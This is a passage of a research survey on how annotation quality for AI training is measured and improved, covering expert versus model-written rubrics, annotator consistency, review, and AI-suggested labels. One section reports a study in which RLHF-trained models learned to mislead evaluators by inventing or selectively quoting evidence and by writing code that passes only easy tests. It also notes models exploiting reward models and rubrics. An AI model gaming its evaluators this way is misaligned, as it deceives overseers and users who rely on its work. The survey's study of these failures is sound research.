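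The score rose by 2.3 points when people did the checking and by 0.1 points when language models did it. Language models that first saw similar comparisons labelled by people did 0.9 points better than those working alone.

The annotators had a good deal of help, so their results don't show that people alone are better judges than models. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, and they could consult the best chatbots as long as they made the final decision themselves. A second experiment measured how much this help mattered by having the same annotators check three similar samples of comparisons under different conditions.

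| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two replies | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also model-written notes on the task and what a good reply needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Without help, people improved the reward model by only 0.4 points, hardly more than the language models did. Reward models trained on the three samples already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gap between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the gain from the full procedure is too large for chance to explain.

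The same people worked under all three conditions, so differences in knowledge between annotators cannot explain the result. The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of instructions and tools, although the full procedure probably also took more time per comparison. Nobody repeated the experiment with specialists, who might need the search engine less or use it better.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

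A project could drop annotators who give inconsistent answers instead of improving annotators' work. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers in preference data do not reflect real preferences. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a harm rating of 100, and gave a reworded version of the request a 0.

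The second example comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. A pair of similar prompts rated by the same person counted as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

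That is a large effect, but it does not show that the new verdicts are better. Somebody who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so this filter tends to keep severe raters and drop people who use the whole scale. In four of the seven prompt pairs, the prompts also differed in meaning and one was more harmful, so an annotator who rated them 20 points apart for that reason would count as inconsistent. Even removing people at random would reverse some close votes. The study did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, so whether doing so would improve the model remains open.

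They also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. To find the more consistent annotators, a project would have had to give everyone some items twice rather than hire people with a certain profile.

Letting annotators choose only one winner loses information, even when they are consistent. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to two or more people, so a label naming a single winner would have discarded at least one of them.

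Chance could explain the number of discarded replies, which the researchers see as evidence of different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted that share at random, two or more replies would have won majority approval on about 80% of prompts, compared with 79% in the study. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of differing viewpoints. Whatever the cause, a reward model trained on a single winner per prompt learns to score the other acceptable replies lower, even if an expert picks the winner.

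### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Training can also make the annotators' job harder, because a model that learns to please evaluators may learn what they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

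The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the passages. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The passage model had two versions, one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies and one on judgements of this kind of answer.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
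|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of such answers | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their work more often. The models that answered questions about passages learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. The programming model learned to write code that passed the simple tests people usually try but failed harder ones. Evaluators were wrong on the passage questions 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

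Lack of time may explain much of this. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read, so even a literature professor could not have finished it. The programming students had relevant training and ten minutes per program, but their error rate still rose by 14 points. The study did not compare them with professional programmers or with students who had an hour.

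Better labels did not prevent the problem. People working without a time limit made the judgements behind the second passage model, but the model trained against software that imitated their judgements, and it could exploit the software wherever the imitation was inaccurate.

The same thing can happen when a rubric supplies the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses models whose scores on the training rubric rise while their replies get worse. Its method converts lists of 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones. Some of its tests use physicians' criteria that were not used in training, because a model's score on the training rubric does not measure what that rubric leaves out.

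### Rubrics written by physicians and by models

In rubric training, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a second model checks each one against a rubric's criteria, and training favors the replies that score well. Expert-written rubrics are expensive, so several teams have compared them with rubrics written by language models. Most of these experiments use HealthBench, whose test rubrics come from physicians.

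In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the same small model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different sources and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 34.8% when trained with rubrics written by physicians, 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote from the prompt alone, and 35.9% with rubrics that the language model wrote when it could also see a reference answer.

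The physicians' rubrics had a 2.8-point advantage over purely model-written ones, but it disappeared when the model writing the rubrics had a good reference answer to work from. The researchers treat the reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance, so expertise may still have contributed to the best result in the form of a sample answer. The differences are also small. In another of the paper's comparisons, rubrics of the same kind as the best ones scored 37.2%, and removing the labels that ranked criteria by importance raised the score to 38.8%.

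*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test of physicians' input. The researchers trained the same model on the same 7,034 medical questions with each of three sets of rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafted the first set. For the second, physicians corrected and extended the drafts until two of them agreed. For the third, the researchers worked with physicians to condense the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, such as how to communicate urgency without alarming a patient, and GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into criteria for each question.

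| Test | Before training | GPT-5.1's drafts | Revised by physicians | Based on the principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 51.1 |
| HealthBench, hard questions | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 | 80.7 |
| Medical language understanding | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| General hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 | 37.0 |
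| Creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 51.0 |

The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench. The questions, their number and the training method stayed the same, so they don't explain the gain. The principles did equally well, and the team applied them to another 16,872 questions without physicians writing anything new. That raised the score to 52.9.

The 4.1 points could understate the value of expertise, because the drafts already drew on some. Three physicians had compared two replies to each question, and GPT-5.1 was given their majority choice before it wrote a draft. The physicians agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.47), but they matched the original users' choices even less often, so their preferences contained information that lay people's did not.

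The comparison could also overstate the effect of medical expertise. The physicians gave the rubrics a second look, but no lay editors or other language model revised the same drafts for comparison. The creative writing score rose by 4.8 points, slightly more than the HealthBench score, although medical knowledge doesn't help with writing stories. Some of the physicians' work may have been ordinary editing, such as making vague criteria easier to check.

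The model scored 3.6 points lower on medical safety and ethics with the revised rubrics than with the drafts. This seems to conflict with the researchers' statement that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behavior more consistent.

The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost about $15,000, at $24 an hour. That averages 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per question, counting everyone who worked on it. Physicians with more time might have improved the rubrics further.

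### Why the size of the gap varies

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports a wider gap. Its system finds human-written criteria from HealthBench that resemble a new case and uses them as examples when writing a rubric. Models trained this way scored 17.9 on HealthBench's hard questions, compared with 10.7 when a single language model wrote the rubrics directly. But the examples and the test came from the same collection, so the model may have learned the preferences of the people who wrote HealthBench's criteria as well as what is medically important. Lyu and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting. A pipeline that combined several language models came close to the score achieved with human examples, but used roughly 80 times as much computation.

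The gap between physician-written and model-written rubrics also depends on which model-written rubrics are used. *RubricHub* (2026) replaced the rubrics published by Gunjal and colleagues with newer model-written ones, which raised a trained model's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. No physician wrote any of the criteria, yet this 14-point difference is larger than any of the gaps between physicians and models above. Comparing experts with a weak automatic method will therefore exaggerate what experts add.

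In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference, about three points on HealthBench, between two automatic methods. Their method has a language model draft five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's replies from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that a weak or evasive reply could satisfy. When they ranked eight models' replies with these rubrics and with physicians' rubrics, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.39.

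Some of that disagreement may come from the physicians. The experiment had no second set of physicians' rubrics for the same questions, so it is unclear how high the correlation could have been. Tkachenko and colleagues also noticed that replies written by experts for HealthBench did not score highly on HealthBench's own expert-written rubrics. Physicians who write good replies and those who write rubrics apparently do not always agree on what a good reply must contain.

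Outside medicine, the results are more scattered. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, by Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, reports that a small model went from meeting 57.9% of criteria to 73.4% after training on about 900 tasks with expert-written rubrics. It also improved on two tests that other teams had designed. This is good evidence that such rubrics work. It does not show that experts had to write them, because the experiment included no rubrics from anyone else and consisted of a single training run. (Surge AI also sells expert data.)

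Mehta and colleagues argue that experts matter, citing a gap of about 27 percentage points from *RubricBench* (2026). *RubricBench* gave judge models either their own rubrics or human-written ones and measured how often they picked the reply that people preferred, but it did not train a chatbot. With human rubrics, accuracy reached about 85%. On safety questions, judges using their own rubrics were right 25% to 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two replies. A score that low suggests that many examples contain an attractive wrong choice. Tkachenko and colleagues say the collection was deliberately filled with challenging cases, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday requests.

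For writing, criteria from people showed no such advantage. *Writer-R1* (2026) had three versions of DeepSeek's model revise their work using criteria from either people or a small rubric-writing model. On a 100-point scale, revisions guided by the small model's criteria scored the same as those guided by people's criteria for one version and two to three points higher for the other two. The experiment tested revision, not training, but the result is what one would expect if good writing criteria depend less on specialist knowledge than good medical criteria do.

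As models improve, experts may be most useful for finding faults that another model would overlook. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, scored 22 models with both human-curated and AI-written rubrics. With the AI-written rubrics, scores were 17.9 points higher on average, and the best model reached 95.2%. Most models kept nearly the same rank, so either kind of rubric could have been used to identify the better ones. The difference matters more for training, because if nearly every reply a model writes meets nearly every criterion, the scores barely differ and the model can learn little from them.

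## Training, instructions, review and language models as substitutes for experts

Few teams can afford an expert for every label, so many look for ways to get similar labels with less expert time. Some hope that annotators will learn the subject by doing the work.

### Learning on the job

Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested this with 25 annotators, who labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which somebody tries to influence a teenager. The annotators marked which of 20 techniques the person used, such as flattery or showing disappointment. Ten were psychologists or communication experts. The other 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers, whom the researchers counted as non-experts. One person from each of the five groups labelled each dialogue.

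Each annotator labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. This gave 150 dialogues both early and late labels. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Krippendorff's alpha that compares whole lists of techniques. If one annotator marks flattery and disappointment and another marks only flattery, they share one technique out of two, which counts as half a match. The models' scores in the table are based on the same kind of overlap.

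| | Early labels | Late labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Agreement (alpha)* | | |
| Experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| *Model's overlap with the test labels* | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 3 examples | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 10 examples | 0.487 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, shown 30 examples | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.268 | 0.275 |

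Agreement rose slightly among experts and hardly changed among non-experts. The change across all annotators was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that practice helps experts more. The annotators kept only about 65% of their earlier technique labels, ranging from 75% for flattery to 41% for the vaguer "liking". They also worked faster and felt more certain, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the people who guessed which articles a chatbot had written.

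Models trained on late labels were slightly better in every comparison. With 30 examples, the gain of 0.015 was several times the usual variation between runs. However, the gain disappeared when the researchers accepted any technique that two of the five annotators had marked, instead of requiring three.

It is also unclear which group's practice produced the gain. Each dialogue had two expert and three non-expert annotators, so every majority included at least one non-expert, and the three non-experts could outvote both experts. Comparing models trained separately on each group's labels would have been more informative, although those labels would have been noisier, with only two or three annotators per dialogue.

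The test labels cause a bigger problem, because they came from the same 25 people. The annotators' most common substitution was replacing "liking" with "labeling". If they developed this habit gradually, the test labels from the main round would partly share it, and a model trained on the late labels would match the test labels better even if the habit was wrong. The researchers also held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, which mixes the effects of practice and instruction. A psychologist from outside the project could have judged the early and late labels without knowing which were which.

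### Feedback through an intermediary

Annotators may improve more if someone tells them what they are doing wrong. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. Both groups wrote test conversations for chatbots that look up passages in a collection of documents before answering. They had to ask hard questions, check the passages, find better ones and correct the chatbot's replies.

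Seven annotators worked for IBM and could message or meet the researchers. Another 40 worked for an outside company, and all their instructions, queries and feedback went through its representative. After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their questions were too easy, improved the instructions, and added hints and a checklist to the software.

| Average per conversation | IBM, pilot | IBM, main task | Outside company, pilot | Outside company, main task |
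|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Replies the annotator corrected | 1.5 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

Both groups improved. The share of replies that needed correction, a sign of hard questions, rose from about 41% to 92% for the IBM group and from 28% to 71% for the outside group. IBM's annotators found more passages partly because they wrote longer conversations. Per question, they found about 2.3 passages, compared with 1.7 for the outside group.

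Reviewers accepted 87% of the IBM group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. The outside company had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations, so the gap was probably wider before that screening. But the reviewers were IBM annotators, who may have preferred work done their way.

The groups differed in more than direct feedback. IBM paid its annotators by the hour, while the outside annotators were paid for each accepted conversation, which rewards speed. IBM's annotators took 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, against 30 to 45 for the outside group. Most of IBM's annotators also had at least five years' experience. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study.

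Their survey gives a small reason for caution about hiring annotators for their background knowledge. All seven IBM annotators put the steps of the task in the right order, although none called themselves an expert in the technology. Some outside annotators who rated their understanding highly got the order wrong. Understanding how such chatbots work was evidently not enough for them to know how to write conversations for this project.

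### Why pictures worked better than more text

Instructions are easier to test because researchers can give different versions to similar people. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 708 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk and 156 workers from four annotation companies outline surgical instruments in images from keyhole operations. They received a short written guide, a longer one with more detail and counterexamples, or the longer one with pictures. The researchers counted an outline as a severe error if it did not overlap with the reference at all.

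The longer text had almost no effect on severe errors (a median change of +0.4% across the five providers). Adding pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34%, and every provider improved. The odds of a severe error with the picture guide were 0.37 times those with the short guide (plausible range 0.28 to 0.50). Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments.

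Some of the benefit of the picture guide may have come from its additional examples rather than the pictures themselves. In a follow-up with the same three kinds of guide, the text versions had 168 and 446 words, while the picture version had 961 and showed more rare cases. A picture also shows annotators exactly what to produce when the task is to outline an instrument. A guide to judging empathy would need example replies with reasons, which the study did not test.

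With other factors held constant, the company annotators' odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of the crowdworkers. They were full-time annotators, not surgeons, so medical expertise does not explain this large advantage. Adding pictures to the instructions did not make up for careless work, since it cut severe errors by a median of 34% among the company annotators but only 14% among the crowdworkers.

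Asking raters a different question can also help. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025), a paper on annotation in education, describes an experiment by Henkel and Hills on students' short answers. When raters chose the better of two answers instead of categorizing each one, alpha rose from 0.66 to 0.80 and accuracy improved by 13%. Such comparisons are useful for ranking students but less useful for deciding whether an answer is good enough, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

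### When a second look finds little

Many companies promise to check annotators' work before delivering it. In the follow-up, *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) obtained outlines from four companies before and after such a check. Each company had experienced reviewers (34 across the four companies) who could correct any outline.

The reviewers made little difference. When they had one of the two longer guides, the median overlap with the reference stayed the same at two companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. Review did not substantially improve quality with the short guide either. Reviewers also left most of the severe errors in place, which matters because a median can miss repairs to a few very bad outlines. Putting effort into the instructions improved quality more than review did.

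The reviewers had the same guide as the annotators, so they could easily have shared their misunderstandings. At IBM, the reviewers had direct contact with the people who designed the task and rejected nearly a third of the outside conversations they checked. Review seems most useful when the reviewer knows something the annotator did not.

### What discussion can prove

Experts who disagree often talk it over until they settle on one label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two of the researchers acted as experts and judged whether 222 short texts were consistent with their sources. Working separately, and without seeing the published labels or the language models' answers, they agreed on 75.7% of the texts (kappa 0.486). After discussion they agreed on 93.2% (kappa 0.851).

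The percentages imply that the experts disagreed on about 54 texts before discussion and 15 afterward, so they settled about 39 disputes. Thomas and colleagues cite the increase in agreement as evidence that discussion improved the labels, but their paper's main argument, that consensus does not prove correctness, applies here too. Kappa would have risen to 1 if one expert had simply given way in all 54 cases, even if the resulting labels were wrong.

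For this task, discussion probably corrected many mistakes, because each expert could point to words in the source. One source described Hillary Clinton as her party's presidential nominee in 2016, and the text to be judged said "She is the nominee in 2016." The published label was "inconsistent," which rereading the source shows to be wrong. Discussion would prove less in the case of the psychiatrists who disagreed on whether a chatbot must state that it is an AI, because rereading would not show either view to be a mistake.

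Experts reread a text only if a group of language models had contradicted its published label, so a mistake shared by the models and the published label would have remained in the final reference labels. The corrections could also move labels only toward the models' joint answer, so models that usually gave that answer were likely to score higher afterward. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Still, the experts upheld the published label in slightly more than half of the contested cases, so they did not simply accept the models' answers.

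A better way to evaluate discussion would be to compare annotators' labels from before and after they talk with an outside standard. Thomas and colleagues suggest using results on a related test as the standard. In their example, trainee tutors wrote free answers and took a multiple-choice test on the same skills. The multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.42 with people's grades for the free answers, and at 0.41 and 0.48 with two language models' grades. The differences are small, and multiple-choice questions measure only part of what a good tutor does. But this method can show whether a grade predicts anything beyond another grader's opinion.

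*Thomson* (2026), a report on continually training language models, recommends, based on its team's experience, that experts first label everything independently and then discuss only selected disagreements. This keeps a confident colleague from influencing everyone at the start. Saving the first labels lets the team check later who changed their mind and whether the new answers were better.

### Sending experts the disputed cases

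Experts' time may be better used if they see only the items that are hard to label. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among language models to find such items. Their task was to identify which of 29 teaching moves, if any, a mathematics tutor made in each utterance. Two experienced educators had written guidelines for this and improved them over six months of weekly labelling and discussion.

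The researchers took the first version of the guidelines and had six language models apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each one as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each gives a different label. If three of the six models choose one label, two choose another and one chooses a third, D is 0.56.

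The two educators then helped to revise the guidelines in three ways. For each revision, the researchers had the six models apply the new guidelines to 4,032 utterances that the educators had labelled, and compared the results.

| Guidelines | Time per expert | Models' match with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | none | 53.1% |
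| Model's revisions, edited by experts (better version) | 0.9 hours | 53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions (best version) | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed utterances and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

A model could not improve the guidelines by itself, because it could identify an unclear boundary but not predict where the experts would draw it. Editing the model's proposed rules helped little, perhaps because plausible rules are easy to approve. Having experts decide real cases and explain their reasons improved the guidelines much more.

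Nonetheless, the study does not show that three hours can replace six months. The educators already knew the task well when they gave their reasons, and they did the labelling exercise last, after the two others. The labelling exercise also affected more of the guidelines, as the 120 utterances they labelled covered 24 labels, while the best set of answers to questions led to revisions of fewer labels. The test labels came from the same two educators, so the result shows how well the guidelines conveyed their judgement to models. Another pair of educators might have judged the utterances differently.

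This way of choosing cases will also miss any mistake that all six models share, because D is then 0.

### Language models as the annotators

A project could also replace all its human annotators with a language model. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli helped popularize this idea in 2023 with a paper reporting that ChatGPT labelled text better than crowdworkers, at a much lower cost. Early tests like theirs mostly used general tasks that require no professional training.

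Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested language models on harder subjects in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* They gave the models the original annotation guidelines for six datasets from finance, biomedicine and law, then compared the models' labels with experts' labels. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five of the six datasets, with newer models and 200 items per dataset. The table gives the best score any model achieved when asked for a direct answer.

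| Task | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between companies, people and other items in financial reports | 67.2% | 67.5% |
| Whether a central bank statement suggests looser or tighter policy | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| How a doctor's plan relates to the patient's assessment | 71.2% | – |
| The role of each part of a COVID-19 abstract | 79.3% | 79.5% |
| Types of clause in contracts | 82.2% | 86.5% |
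| The function of each section of a court decision | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The 2024 paper describes models as around 35% behind experts on average. This exaggerates the gap, because those experts supplied the reference labels, and a second group of lawyers would not have matched every label either. The scores still show that the models' subject knowledge, though sufficient by the standards of professional exams, was not enough to apply someone else's labelling scheme.

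Telling the models to work step by step made no reliable difference. It raised GPT-4o's average by 0.9 points in the first test and lowered it by 0.4 in the second. Models built to reason at length were only slightly better, and few of the differences were statistically significant. Letting three models discuss their labels helped in the 2025 test, but one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its answer even when another model had the right one.

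These models are now well out of date. Tests published in 2026 use somewhat newer ones, and the results depend heavily on the task. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts assessed 24 research papers on microbes and cancer. Adding GPT-5's responses to the experts' did not change agreement within the group, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro's lowered it significantly. With 24 papers, the test could have missed a small drop, but GPT-5 evidently did not disagree with the experts much more than they disagreed with each other.

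Results for translation were less encouraging. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models mark translation errors under the scheme that Freitag's team used to compare professionals with crowds. The table shows F1 scores for the match between marked passages in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation.

| Kind of error | Two people | A person and a model (range for the four models) |
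|---|---|---|
| Any error | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

The models came close to people on mistranslations but rarely marked the same minor errors as people did. This weakness matters more as translations improve, because minor errors increasingly separate one good system from another. People did not agree well on minor errors either, so a model that differed from them was not necessarily wrong. The results could probably have been better, since the researchers chose Google's cheaper Flash model over its Pro version and turned reasoning off or down for the other three models.

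*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), a smaller study, shows that high agreement among models does not guarantee accuracy. It used three models to classify passages of privacy policies. Their kappa was 0.858, higher than that of most groups of experts in this report. Their accuracy was 81.3% on passages where three human experts had all agreed and 57.7% where the experts had differed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because if the reference for a disputed passage is the view of two experts out of three, an expert picked at random from the panel would match it only 67% of the time.

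*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither trained non-experts nor models labelled evaluative language consistently enough to train a classifier. One cause was that the guidelines never stated whether to count implied evaluations. A more capable model's labels might match the researchers' intention more often, but the researchers would still have to decide whether implied evaluations count.

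None of these tests used the strongest models available in late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Current models may well avoid errors that came from missing knowledge or weak reasoning. It is harder to predict how much they will improve on labels that depend on one group's conventions, such as where a section of a court decision begins to serve a different function.

### How suggestions change people's labels

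Many projects compromise by having a model propose labels and a person approve them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how this affects the person's judgement. They published their hypotheses in advance and recruited 410 crowdworkers to label themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Some worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

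| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, with people's majority labels as the reference | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions. People accepted most of the labels even when told that they came from an AI. They also took longer with the suggestions than without them, partly because they had to answer an added question about how helpful the suggestions were.

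GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 without any change to the model. A developer who used the assisted labels as a test set would have concluded that GPT-4 was good at this task, even though people working alone disagreed with it about half the time. The choice of labels could also change a study's conclusions. Working without help, a majority of annotators found only four quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when they had suggestions.

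Some of the 15 additional quotes may really have mentioned data, and people working alone may have overlooked them. The experiment had no independent reference labels to distinguish useful reminders from undue influence. Almaghout and colleagues cite a translation study in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with AI help and 0.5 without it. Here too, the annotators with AI help may have missed fewer errors, or they may have accepted false ones.

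Suggestions will raise agreement even when they contain no information. Two people who guess at random on a yes-or-no question agree half the time. If each instead accepts a shared suggestion 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, each gives the suggested answer with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. They then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Anyone who judged quality by agreement would think the annotators had improved.

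Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who may be more likely to reject a bad suggestion in their own field but may also be just as willing to approve a plausible one. The expert who reviewed the restaurant labels in Donhauser's study left 93% of them unchanged. Those labels came from people and may have been good, but the figure alone does not show how many the expert would have chosen without seeing them first. A project can find out by hiding the suggestions on a random sample of items and comparing the two sets of labels.

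### What the substitutes cost

Prices for the same work are hard to find, and the available figures come from different tasks. Better work does not always cost more. In a 2024 study by Rädsch and colleagues, four annotation companies charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what Mechanical Turk cost for outlining surgical instruments in the same images. The companies delivered no obviously fake work, while about a fifth of the images annotated on Mechanical Turk were spam.

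Nahum and colleagues estimated that labels from language models cost 100 to 1,000 times less than those from people. This estimate leaves out the experts' time for writing guidelines and checking the results. Expert labels cost much more than crowd labels. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 scores and comparisons of legal documents from 51 lawyers. It valued this work at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, assuming $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 for others.

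Methods that combine AI with human annotators save less. Almaghout and colleagues cite one project that used AI to filter out segments without errors, which cut its translation annotation budget by 24%, and another that had people correct a model's marks, which reduced annotation time by up to 12%.

A project could save more by sending experts only the items on which models disagree, but it would risk accepting wrong labels on which the models agree. Suppose 1,000 legal texts need a label and an expert label costs $16, so having lawyers label everything would cost $16,000. In the study of privacy policies, all three models gave the same label 78% of the time. At that rate, lawyers would label the other 220 texts for $3,520. In Kohli's experiment, however, unanimous models were wrong 9% of the time, which would mean about 70 wrong labels among the 780 texts that no lawyer saw. Having lawyers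 label a random 100 of those texts would cost another $1,600 and give a rough estimate of how many of the 780 labels were wrong.
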